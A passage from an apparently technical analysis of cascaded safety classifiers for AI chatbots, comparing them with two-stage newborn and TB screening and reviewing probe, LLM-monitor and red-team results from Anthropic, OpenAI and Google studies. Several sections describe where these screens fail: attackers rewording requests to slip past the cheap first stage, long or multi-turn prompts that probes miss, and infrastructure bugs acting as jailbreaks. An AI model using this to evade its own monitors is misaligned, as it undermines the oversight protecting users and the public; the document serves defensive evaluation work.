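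Minnesota's experience was less reassuring. *Neonatal Screening for Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia in Turkey* cites an 11-year review in which the share of missed cases doubled after the state adopted two stages. The first stage missed seven babies and the second missed four. *Wisconsin's Screening Algorithm for the Identification of Newborns with Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia* describes a Minnesota review differently, with 15 missed cases, four of which had normal first-stage results. Both accounts are second-hand, so it is unclear which stage missed more cases, but they agree that each stage missed some.

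### Tuberculosis and COVID-19: the case for OR

WHO's tuberculosis guidance allows programmes to combine questions about symptoms with a chest X-ray in parallel or in series. In the parallel version, which is an OR rule, everyone gets both, and anyone with a symptom or an abnormal X-ray gets a diagnostic test. In a serial version, which is an AND rule, only people with symptoms get an X-ray, and only those with an abnormal X-ray get the diagnostic test.

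The AND rule needs far fewer X-rays and diagnostic tests, but it misses everyone who has tuberculosis without symptoms, however good the X-ray is. The OR rule therefore suits a programme that can afford to X-ray everyone and aims to find early disease. For latent tuberculosis, an infection that hasn't made the person ill, Fanshawe and colleagues mention a serial strategy in which only people with a positive skin test get a blood test.

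COVID-19 antibody tests allow a numerical comparison, though the data come from a laboratory study rather than a screening programme. *A new combination testing methodology to identify accurate and economical point-of-care testing* (Jain, Jónasson and colleagues, 2021) examines whether combinations of cheap tests could meet official standards that none of the tests met alone. The study used blood samples from 300 people who had been infected and 500 samples from before the pandemic. The table shows the results for two of the tests, with precision calculated for a population in which 1% have antibodies.

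| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopanda II alone | 82.7% | 98.5% | 36% |
| SureScreen alone | 88.0% | 99.2% | 53% |
| Either positive (OR) | 98.4% | 98.0% | 33% |
| Both positive (AND) | 72.3% | 99.6% | 65% |

The OR rule meets the British standard of 98% for both sensitivity and specificity, and no other pair in the study did. But that standard doesn't take the base rate into account. If 1% of the people tested have antibodies, two out of three positive results would be wrong. Individuals who rely on their own result can't correct for this, although researchers can when they use a survey to estimate how many people have antibodies.

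The AND rule roughly halves the share of positives that are wrong, a much smaller improvement than independence predicts. Both rules' sensitivities are within a percentage point of the values expected under independence. But if the tests' errors were independent, both tests would be positive for only 0.012% of uninfected people, giving the AND rule a precision of 98%. The observed rate was 0.4%, about 33 times higher. With at most 500 uninfected samples, that rate represents no more than two people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. It still illustrates how a couple of shared errors can undo most of the gain from an AND rule. Jain and colleagues note that American guidance referred laboratories to an online calculator that assumes independence.

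Jain and colleagues' own method ranks each combination of test results by the share of people with that combination who had antibodies, much like the ranking by likelihood ratio described earlier. With three tests, it reached a sensitivity of 95.8% at a specificity of 99.6%, which is far more sensitive than the AND pair at the same specificity. However, they used the same samples to choose the best combinations and to measure their accuracy, so both figures are probably somewhat too high.

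### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

The newborn programmes resemble an AI cascade in that they look for something very rare, run a cheap test on everyone, and send 1% or 2% of samples to a better test. However, an AI operator may not get similar results.

Medical programmes can often test again later. People with inconclusive HIV results return after two weeks, and WHO also recommends that a different health worker retest everyone diagnosed as positive before treatment begins. In WHO's model of the three-test strategy at a base rate of 1%, 978 of 1,000 infected people are diagnosed, 12 are wrongly cleared and about ten get an inconclusive result. Retesting gives the programme another chance to find those ten. Texas screens every baby twice, at one or two days old and again at one or two weeks, according to *2023 APHL/ISNS Newborn Screening Symposium* (2023). The second sample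 may reveal a disease that the first didn't.

An AI service that blocks harmful answers has to do so before the user sees them. It can store the exchange and examine it again later, which may help to identify a dangerous user, but it can't take back an answer the user has seen. Rerunning the same classifier on the unchanged text would also add little.

Time also limits the choice of second test. The laboratory in New South Wales gets mass spectrometry results for a day's batch within two hours, and the programme reported every suspected case by the ninth day of life. A two-hour delay matters little in newborn screening but would make a chatbot unusable.

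A baby's hormones also don't change in response to the test, so New Zealand can expect its first stage to keep missing roughly the same kind of case at roughly the same rate. Users of an AI system can reword a request until it passes, and under an AND rule they only need to get past one of the two stages. Sensitivity measured on people who weren't trying to evade the classifier may therefore be much higher than sensitivity against people who are.

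New Zealand reported no missed cases of the severe, salt-wasting form, and all ten known misses were milder. This is partly because more severe disease tends to disturb the hormones more, so the most serious cases are the easiest to detect. The opposite may be true of harmful requests, since someone planning a serious attack has more reason to disguise their request than someone who is merely curious.

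## Experiments on labelled data

Researchers have run AI classifiers that use little compute and ones that use more on the same labelled items, so they can count the errors that the earlier calculations assumed. But harmful items make up a much larger share of these test sets than of live traffic, which affects both which items a cascade should escalate and how precise its flags are.

### Escalating the middle of the ranking

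McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes exchanges, in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. This category is broader than harmful outputs and includes ordinary requests for medical or investment advice. Their main probe reads one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and learns how much weight to give each token. They trained it on exchanges that GPT-4o wrote. The test items came from six other datasets, including medical notes and attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o also labelled the test items, and the researchers dropped any that it rated ambiguous. An operator can't drop ambiguous exchanges from live traffic, so the test was probably easier than real use.

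The second stage was a language model with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, either prompted or fine-tuned. McKenzie and colleagues ranked all the exchanges by probe score and sent the language model a set percentage closest to the median. They averaged the probe's and the language model's scores for these exchanges and kept the probe's score for the rest. They also tried sending the top or bottom of the ranking, and replacing the probe's score with the language model's instead of averaging, but the results were less consistent.

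The cascade typically matched the area under the ROC curve of the second stage alone, with a half to a third of the compute. For example, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters did as well checking only the 40% of exchanges closest to the median probe score as it did checking all of them. Even a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters, which was less accurate than the probe, improved the probe's results, so the two must have made somewhat different errors. No cascade beat the strongest second stage, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, used alone, though some came close with a fraction of the compute.

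The selection rule would fail on rare harm. The test sets were balanced, so the median lay roughly between the high-stakes and low-stakes exchanges, where the probe is least certain. In live traffic with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the median exchange is ordinary and harmless.

For the normal-score classifier A from the earlier examples, the 40% of exchanges closest to the median of a balanced set include nearly 80% of the errors A makes with its cut-off at the midpoint. But at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, sending the 40% closest to the median to the second stage catches only about 6% of harmful exchanges, because most of the others score well above the median. The operator should place the band around the cut-off rather than the median.

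McKenzie and colleagues suggest using their probes as a first filter at false positive rates of 20% to 40%, where they catch many more high-stakes cases than at 1%. When harm is rare, such a filter sends 20% to 40% of all traffic to the second stage, so it can reduce that stage's compute by a factor of 2.5 to 5 at most. For a larger reduction, the first stage must stay sensitive at a much lower false positive rate.

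### Two cut-offs and three error weights

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It uses the band rule, so a probe classifies the clear cases and a prompted language model, usually Flash, classifies the uncertain ones.

To compare classifiers, they combined the error rates on several test sets into a weighted average. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, misses have a weight of 5, and false alarms on "hard negatives" have a weight of 2. Hard negatives are harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a well-known data breach. The weights apply to error rates rather than to numbers of errors, so they imply a miss-to-false-alarm cost ratio R that depends on the base rate p. Comparing one set of attacks with one set of ordinary traffic gives

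p × R / (1 − p) = 5 / 50

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, R is about 1,000.

The published results seem to use a weight of 2 for misses, not 5. With a weight of 5, the error rates listed for the individual test sets give a weighted error of 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, but the paper reports 2.04% and 2.64%. A weight of 2 reproduces both reported figures almost exactly and would make R about 400. Flash has the lower error with either weight.

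A larger change in the weights reverses the order. Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses a weight of 1, which makes the implied R five times smaller. With that weight, the selected probe has an error of 0.88% and Flash 1.32%, and Flash falls from first to eighth among the classifiers. A prompted language model such as Flash returns only a verdict, so its miss and false-alarm rates don't depend on the weights. The probe has an adjustable cut-off, which is higher when misses have a low weight. The higher cut-off reduced the probe's false alarms on ordinary short prompts from 0.7% to 0.2%, but increased its misses on attacks spread over several turns of conversation from 26% to 39%. Kramár and colleagues later raised the weight because they considered the miss rates too high. An operator who cares less about misses might not need the second stage.

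With the final weights, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. At its best setting, it sent 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main results, or about 3% according to an appendix. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts cost the same to check, escalating 8% would reduce the cost only about 12-fold, and escalating 3% about 33-fold. The 50-fold figure may refer to a cheaper setting with a slightly higher error, or the escalated prompts may have been shorter than average, since some test prompts contain around a million tokens.

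The gain in accuracy is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals of most settings overlap, and Kramár and colleagues warn against reading much into how the settings rank. Most of the cascade's uncertainty comes from the probe, because another 100 training runs could have produced a better or worse probe. The researchers also chose the best setting from a curve plotted on the test data, which probably understates its error slightly. The cost saving is much better supported. Even if the cascade is no more accurate than Flash, it gives similar results while running Flash on less than a tenth of the prompts.

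Using the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage gave worse results than Flash at every level of cost, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's reasoning. Pro raised fewer false alarms, but it missed 16% of short attacks, compared with 8.6% for Flash. Escalating more prompts than was optimal also increased the error, because the language model's verdict then replaced the probe's in cases where the probe was usually right.

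### Averaging a probe with a separate classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers at a fixed, low false positive rate, which is closer to what an operator needs. They set each cut-off so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. That allows at most about 1,000 false alarms per million conversations.

The attacks came from about 7,000 exchanges in which people hired to test the system tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers used only exchanges from testers whose work was not used to train the classifiers. A language model graded whether each answer was detailed enough to be harmful. An attack counted as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point while the system was producing the answer.

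One experiment compared a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 with two separate classifiers. The "small" one was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the "extra-small" one was about a third of its size. With the probe alone, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. This was better than the extra-small classifier and almost as good as the small one, and the probe needed negligible extra compute. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Two classifiers that refuse equally few ordinary conversations can therefore differ greatly in how often they refuse harmless chemistry questions.

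Cunningham and colleagues averaged the logits of the probe and the small classifier. Logits are the scores before the function σ maps them to the range from 0 to 1. The average stopped more attacks than either classifier alone. It also did better than an average of the two separate classifiers, which takes more compute to run.

The researchers chose the weight for each average by minimising successful attacks on the test set, so the reported results are somewhat optimistic. The bias is probably small for the average of the probe and the small classifier, because equal weights, which need no tuning, came close to the best result.

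The probe helped more than a second language model because its errors differed more. Across the attack attempts, the probe and the small classifier ordered the items less similarly, as measured by rank correlation, than the two separate classifiers did. All the classifiers trained on similar data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. The probe uses the protected model's activations, while the others use only the text.

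This correlation covers only attack attempts. As the covariance formulas showed, false alarms under the AND rule depend on how often both classifiers wrongly flag the same harmless exchange. An operator would have to measure that overlap separately, for instance by running both classifiers on WildChat.

Cunningham and colleagues then used the pair as a cascade. The small classifier ran only on exchanges that the probe escalated, and the average of the two scores determined the verdict on those exchanges. The cascade stopped more attacks than the small classifier running on everything, with about one hundredth of the computing. Since the probe uses almost no computing, the small classifier must have done only about 1% of its usual work. The company's production system uses a more lenient cut-off and escalates several times as much.

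This agrees with the earlier calculation for normal scores, in which a cascade that used the weighted sum also caught more than B alone.

### When escalation helps and when it doesn't

*Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (Hua, Baskerville and colleagues, 2025) also found that two monitors together can outperform either one at the same budget. The combination helps only if the second stage corrects more of the first stage's errors on escalated items than it introduces.

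*CT0* (2026) describes a cybersecurity model with a quick mode, which classifies a request after reading it once, and a slower mode, which writes out its answer token by token. The cascade uses the slow mode only when the quick mode's verdict is uncertain. Where one mode was much better than the other, the cascade scored between the two. The quick mode was almost perfect at detecting whether a model had refused a request, and adding the slow mode lowered the score by 14.2 points. The slow mode was almost perfect at judging the results of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system), and the cascade scored 8.3 points lower. An operator might still choose the cascade for penetration tests to save computing, but for detecting refusals it uses more computing than the quick mode alone and makes more errors.

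It therefore makes sense to compare a cascade with its first stage alone as well as with its second. *False Floors* (2026) did this for systems that send each request to either a cheap or an expensive language model. It found that most of the saving came from using the cheap one, so a large saving in such a system is not evidence that the escalation rule works.

The best possible escalation rule would use the second stage only where it corrects the first. *SafeRoute* (2025) estimates how much such a rule could achieve with two safety classifiers from Meta, which have 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. It measures them by the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

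F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The small classifier scored 0.67 and the large one 0.71. A hypothetical rule based on advance knowledge of the small classifier's errors scored much higher than either, and it ran the large classifier on only a small share of the items.

Operators cannot use that rule because it needs the correct labels. *SafeRoute* instead trains a third classifier, a router, to predict which items are hard for the small model. Its input is the small model's internal representation of the last token, which contains more information than the model's final score. The band rule never escalates an item that the small model misclassifies with high confidence, because the item's score lies outside the band. A trained router could in principle recognise such an item. But training it requires labelled examples of these errors, and for rare harm the most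 important examples are missed attacks, which are the hardest to collect.

### Benchmark precision at a low base rate

Like precision, F1 depends on the share of harmful items in the test set. To estimate precision on live traffic, a reader can first recover the false positive rate from the published figures:

fpr = sens × (1 − precision) / precision × harmful share / harmless share

where the two shares are those of the test set. The last factor is 1 if half of the items are harmful.

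*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) reports the precision and sensitivity of probes on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B for three public datasets. The table uses these figures to estimate the results for a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful. The estimates assume that half of each test set was harmful, since the paper doesn't give the shares.

| | WildJailbreak | BeaverTails | Aegis 2.0 |
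|---|---|---|---|
| Precision on the test set | 99.7% | 84.1% | 85.8% |
| Sensitivity | 98.5% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| Implied false positive rate | 0.3% | 15.4% | 13.5% |
| Harmful exchanges caught, per million | 98.5 | 81 | 81 |
| False alarms, per million | about 3,000 | about 154,000 | about 135,000 |
| Precision at 1 in 10,000 | 3.2% | 0.05% | 0.06% |

On BeaverTails, five out of six flags were correct. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about one in 1,900 would be correct. Precision would still be very low under different assumptions about the share of harmful items in the test set. If 40% were harmful, the false positive rate would be about 10% and the precision 0.08%. If 60% were, the false positive rate would be about 23% and the precision 0.035%.

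The WildJailbreak result looks much better, but the test included only direct requests, which are presumably the easiest to classify because they state their purpose openly. Khatri and colleagues left out the dataset's adversarial prompts because they wanted to classify what a prompt asks for, not detect jailbreaks.

An F1 score alone isn't enough for the conversion. On a balanced test set, a classifier with an F1 of 0.827, the probe's score on BeaverTails, could have any false positive rate between 0 and about 42%, and classifiers at the two extremes would suit very different places in a cascade. One with no false positives would catch 70.5% of harmful items, while one that catches every harmful item would wrongly flag about 42% of harmless ones.

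This limits what an operator can learn from comparisons such as the one in *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Across eight language models and five datasets, an existing method that classifies prompts from a model's hidden states had average F1 scores of 73% to 76%. Asking the same models directly whether a prompt was harmful gave 83% to 87%. *Prefix Probing* also proposes a method that needs little computation, which compares how likely the model is to begin its answer with a phrase of agreement or with a refusal. This method scored 79% to 86% and might make a good first stage, but to judge that, the operator would need its sensitivity at a chosen false positive rate.

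A classifier with low precision can still be useful as a first stage. Suppose the BeaverTails probe passes the exchanges it flags to classifier B from the running example, which has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.1%. If their errors are independent, the cascade catches 73 harmful exchanges per million and raises about 154 false alarms, so its precision is 32%. B runs on 15% of traffic, compared with 5% when A is the first stage. The extra computing may be acceptable, but B can't recover the 19 harmful exchanges per million that the probe misses.

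Language models used as the second stage also have low precision when they run alone. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 91% of short attacks and wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts. If 1 in 10,000 prompts were an attack, about 3% of its flags would be correct.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

The conversion assumes that the probe performs equally well on live traffic, but its sensitivity can fall sharply on attacks that differ from its training examples. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one dataset of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, using models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, accuracy was over 98%. On two unfamiliar datasets that contain only harmful prompts, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts. Probes on larger models did no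 better than probes on small ones.

To find out what the probes had learnt, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also changed the wording and structure, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100%. They had apparently learnt the phrasing of requests in the harmful datasets. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. Within a single pair of datasets, a program that only counted words and short phrases did about as well as the probes.

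These probes are a poor guide to what a well-funded company could build, because their training data was very narrow. McKenzie and colleagues' probes were trained on more varied synthetic exchanges and had an average area under the ROC curve above 0.91 on datasets not used in training. They still made some similar mistakes. One probe rated a question about leaving through an emergency exit as high-stakes because of the word "emergency", and it could rate a request for help with "responsible money laundering" as low-stakes.

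The two studies also use different measures. The area under the curve depends only on how a probe ranks the exchanges within a dataset. If all the scores are lower in a new dataset, the ranking may be just as good, but a fixed cut-off may miss most of the harmful exchanges. Wang and colleagues used a fixed cut-off, as a deployed system does. Some of the failures they found might disappear with a new cut-off, but the operator would need labelled examples of the new kind of attack to set it.

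Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and a few conversations, then tested them on several kinds of attack. The table shows the share of attacks that each classifier missed.

| | Short prompts | Very long prompts | Several turns | Known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% |
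| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% |

The classifiers perform fairly similarly on short prompts. The differences on long prompts come largely from how each probe combines its scores for individual tokens. The linear probe averages over the whole prompt, so hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens outweigh a short attack. The ordinary attention probe uses a weighted average, which has the same problem to a lesser degree. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so the rest of the prompt can't lower the score.

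Taking the highest score can also cause false alarms, because a longer prompt has more harmless passages that might score highly. One probe that took the maximum over single tokens missed none of the long attacks but wrongly flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. As a first stage, it would send the language model nearly half of the long prompts, which take the most compute to process. Training on long prompts worked better. It reduced an attention probe's misses to 1.3%, with false alarms on 1.2% of harmless long prompts, but made training 22 times as expensive.

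Language models can also miss long attacks. Flash Lite, the cheapest of the three Gemini models tested, missed more than half of them, so a small language model can be a worse first stage than a well-designed probe.

In a cascade, the second stage can't catch harmful exchanges that the first stage misses. Suppose classifier A in the running example still catches 95% of ordinary attacks but only 12% of very long ones, like the ordinary attention probe, and that a fifth of the harmful exchanges are very long. If B is unaffected, the cascade catches about 71 of every 100 harmful exchanges instead of 85.5. Running B on everything would still catch 90, and each additional catch would now take about 5 million units instead of 21 million, which makes using B alone more attractive.

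The operator would probably not notice the failure in the usual statistics. The number of escalated exchanges would fall by only 17 from about 50,000 per million. Precision would fall from 63% to 59%, but the operator would have to label the final flags to see this, and an ordinary decline in attacks would look the same.

When the first stage has a known weakness, the operator can bypass it for the affected inputs. For example, the screen could send every very long prompt straight to B. This adds little compute overall if such prompts are rare, though each one takes much more compute to check than a short one. For a new style of attack, there may be no such simple rule, and the probe needs new training examples.

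McKenzie and colleagues significantly improved their probe by adding 32 labelled exchanges from the target dataset, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Half of the 32 exchanges were high-stakes, however. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an operator labelling random traffic would need about 160,000 exchanges to find 16 harmful ones, and more to find 16 of the new kind.

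## Red-team tests and live traffic

A screen that catches most of a fixed set of attacks may still fail against people who keep changing their requests until one works. Companies test for this by red-teaming, or inviting people to try to break the system. They also run new screens on live traffic to see how many ordinary requests the screens would refuse. Anthropic has published both kinds of result for four versions of its screen for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, two of which are cascades.

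### A cascade of two language models

Anthropic's first cascade uses the two separate classifiers from the fixed-dataset tests. The extra-small one runs first. The small one, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, runs second and takes about three times as much compute. Cunningham and colleagues again set the second stage's cut-off so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations if it ran alone, but they set the first stage's cut-off low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal red-teaming. The first stage checks all traffic and escalates about 10% of it to the second.

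The cost formula for a cascade fits these figures well. If one run of the second stage costs 1, the average cost per exchange is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

and the first stage accounts for 0.33 / 0.43, or 77%, of the total. Cunningham and colleagues report the same share.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier it replaced, which was based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Most of this saving came from the updated classifier in the second stage. According to Cunningham and colleagues, that classifier alone cut compute threefold, which leaves a factor of only 1.8 for cascading. If the old classifier used 100 units, the new second stage would use 33 on all traffic and the cascade uses 18.5, so the updated classifier accounts for about four fifths of the units saved. The formula gives a slightly larger factor for cascading, 2.3, but its inputs are rounded. If the first stage used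 40% as much compute as the second and 12% of traffic were escalated, the factor would be 1.9, and the first stage would still account for 77% of the cascade's compute.

Eliminating the second stage's share would have reduced the total by only 23%, so any larger saving had to come from the first stage.

### A probe as the first stage

Anthropic's final system replaces the first stage with a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it screens. The probe keeps a running average of its scores as the model writes, so one odd token is unlikely to trigger it. When the average passes a cut-off, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange. The verdict then depends on

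0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system uses about one eighth of the compute of the first cascade. The formula for a cascade's compute accounts for nearly all of this reduction. Using almost no compute in the first stage brings the total down to 23% of the first cascade's, and lowering the escalation rate from 10% to 5.5% brings it down to about 13%. The reduction here comes from the design of the cascade, since the second stage is much the same as before.

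### What the red-teamers found

Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers eight questions about weapons and offered up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all of them. A language model graded each answer against a list of key facts. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. A method was considered a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions.

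The table adds 95% confidence intervals to the published counts, treating vulnerabilities as rare, independent events.

| | Separate input and output classifiers | Single exchange classifier | First cascade | Final system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing (oldest system = 100) | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Red-team attempts | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
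| Vulnerabilities per million attempts | 18.7 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| 95% interval | 10 to 32 | 1 to 32 | 3 to 21 | 0.1 to 28 |
| Refusals on live traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust of the four, but the counts are too small to establish that. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the oldest one, it would still do this well or better about 15% of the time. The evidence that it improves on the first cascade is even weaker. At that cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of seeing one or none is nearly 50%. Anthropic would need about eight million attempts on each system to show reliably that 5.1 vulnerabilities per million attempts is better than 8.8.

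The first cascade and the single classifier have almost identical rates, but red-teamers found only five vulnerabilities in the cascade and two in the single classifier. With so few, the cascade's true rate could be anywhere from a sixth of the single classifier's to ten times as high, so the similar rates are weak evidence that cascading did not reduce robustness.

The three newer systems all judge the answer in the context of the request. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, or 8.1 per million, which is 43% of the oldest system's rate, with an interval from 15% to 112%. Judging the request and answer together probably helps, though the result falls just short of the usual standard of significance.

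These intervals understate the uncertainty. One skilled person may find several related vulnerabilities, so the events aren't independent. Anthropic also changed the rules between campaigns. For both cascades, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with grading criteria, stopped counting attempts against a credit limit, and shifted the rewards towards methods that work on every question. The credit change could lower the number of vulnerabilities per attempt, and the samples could raise it. The count of attempts includes only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. This filter was meant to exclude people who weren't really red-teaming, but it makes the denominator depend partly on the classifier being tested.

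Results for full universal jailbreaks have the same problem. Red-teamers found four that got the oldest system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. They found one on the single classifier, after 100 hours, and none on either cascade. This is weak evidence that the final system is robust, because even at the oldest system's rate, red-teamers would have about a one in three chance of finding none in 198,000 attempts. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

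Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the final system's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery on any other system. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will tend to take less time than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally hard to break.

The evidence is much stronger for the saving in computing than for the gain in robustness. It supports the conclusion that the final system uses about one-fortieth as much computing as the single classifier, and the tests showed no sign of a large loss in robustness.

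### Refusals on live traffic

Anthropic measured the final system's refusals in a shadow deployment, in which a screen scores live traffic but doesn't act on the results. The system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and would have refused 0.050% of queries. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported 0.38% for the original system.

Little of this fall in the refusal rate came from the cascade. Anthropic's later version of the same two-classifier design, which had no cascade, already refused only 0.073% of queries. The first cascade refused 0.036%, and the final one refused about 140 more queries per million, an increase of 39%.

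The difference may partly reflect the traffic, because Cunningham and colleagues measured the other rates in the first week after each deployment, and the systems guarded different models. But the probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did on fixed test data, so traffic probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

Most operators would probably accept the extra refusals in exchange for the lower cost. If the oldest system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as the original one did, the first cascade would add 6.6% and the final system 0.8%. The operator would save the cost of serving about 400 exchanges for each extra refusal.

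Live traffic also shows the benefit of having the probe escalate exchanges instead of refusing them. If the probe refused every exchange it escalates, it would refuse 55,000 queries per million. The final system would refuse only 500 of those, or about one in 110.

### How an attacker changes the theory

The earlier calculations assumed a fixed set of harmful exchanges, with each classifier missing some of them. An attacker, however, searches for exchanges that the classifiers miss. To go undetected, an exchange has to get past only one classifier under the AND rule, but both under the OR rule.

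Repeated attempts widen the gap. In the running example, a harmful exchange has a 14.5% chance of passing the AND rule, 10% of passing B alone and 0.5% of passing the OR rule. If each new attempt were an independent draw, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts would be 79% against the AND rule, 65% against B alone and 5% against the OR rule.

The OR rule achieves this while raising about 51,000 false alarms per million exchanges. For a fairer comparison, the table below fixes the overall false positive rate at 0.1%, using the normal-score A and B again. An attacker "beats" a classifier by making harmful exchanges get the same distribution of scores from it as harmless ones.

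| Rule | Sensitivity, ordinary harmful exchanges | Attacker beats A | Attacker beats B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 46% | 46% | 0.1% |
| Best OR | 48% | 45% | 4% |
| Best AND | 58% | 12% | 0.5% |
| Cascade, weighted sum decides | 66% | 11% | 3% |
| Weighted sum on all traffic | 70% | 28% | 2% |

Against an attacker who can evade A, the cascades lose their lead over B alone and catch only about a quarter as many harmful exchanges as it does, because most of the disguised exchanges never reach B or the weighted sum. The OR rule does better than the AND rule whether the attacker evades A or B, but no rule does well when the attacker evades B, because A catches little at such a low false positive rate.

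An operator can make the cascade more resistant to attack by escalating more traffic. Suppose A escalates half of the traffic instead of 17%, and the operator raises B's cut-off to keep false alarms at 0.1%. Sensitivity to ordinary harmful exchanges falls from 58% to 54%, but sensitivity to an attacker who beats A rises from 12% to 27%. B then runs three times as often. When the calculation left out attackers, it favoured a stricter first stage because B would run less often. Red-team results should therefore influence the escalation rate as well as the final cut-off.

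To avoid the second stage of Anthropic's final system, an attacker has to keep an exchange's probe score below a cut-off that about 6% of ordinary traffic exceeds. That is much harder than staying below a cut-off that only one exchange in 2,000 exceeds.

Harmful content reaches the user only if the model writes it and the screen lets it through. The model's refusals and the screen therefore work together like an OR rule, even when the screen itself combines its classifiers with AND. Combining them helps most if the refusals and the screen fail on different requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers for this reason.

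A software fault can defeat any of these rules, including both OR and AND, because it may let an attacker past every classifier at once. Cunningham and colleagues found during red-teaming that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could work as effective jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole system end to end.

### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's screen for biological weapons uses a different kind of first stage, a fast classifier that decides only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, assigns the content to a category of biological threat and decides whether the user may see it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the screen covers all traffic of the product of that name, an assistant that can carry out tasks online. OpenAI reused the models for GPT-5, and its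 *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reprints their test results.

| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Separate biology from other topics | Separate dangerous biology from other biology |
| Sensitivity | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision on the test set | 73.7% | 64.7% |

If both sensitivities applied to the same dangerous exchanges, this AND cascade would catch 80% of them with independent errors and between 79.8% and 83.8% however the two stages' errors overlapped. The overlap matters little here because the first stage misses so few dangerous exchanges.

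The test sets are a bigger source of uncertainty. The reasoning monitor's set included borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so its sensitivity to typical dangerous requests is probably higher. The topic classifier's figure covers all biology, but its sensitivity to disguised requests, which matter most, could be lower.

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, describes the model's training and the monitor together as "moderately robust". It warns that sophisticated users may well succeed more often than the 84% figure suggests.

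With a topic classifier, the escalation rate depends on how common the topic is, not how common harm is. On the test set, the classifier flagged about 1.3 items for every item that was about biology. If 3% of a service's traffic were about biology and this ratio held, the classifier would escalate about 4% of traffic, similar to the rate for Anthropic's probe. For a customer that does biological research, it would escalate nearly everything and save almost no computation. The advantage of a topic classifier is that the first stage doesn't have to judge whether a request is harmful, which is harder than identifying its topic.

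OpenAI also argues that an attacker would have to get past the model's refusals and every layer of the screen. That isn't quite right within a single check, where an attacker has to get past only one of the two stages, because content that the topic classifier lets through never reaches the reasoning monitor. But the system checks the user's messages, the results from external tools and the final answer separately, and an attacker has to get past a stage at each of these points. The system is therefore an OR rule made up of AND cascades.

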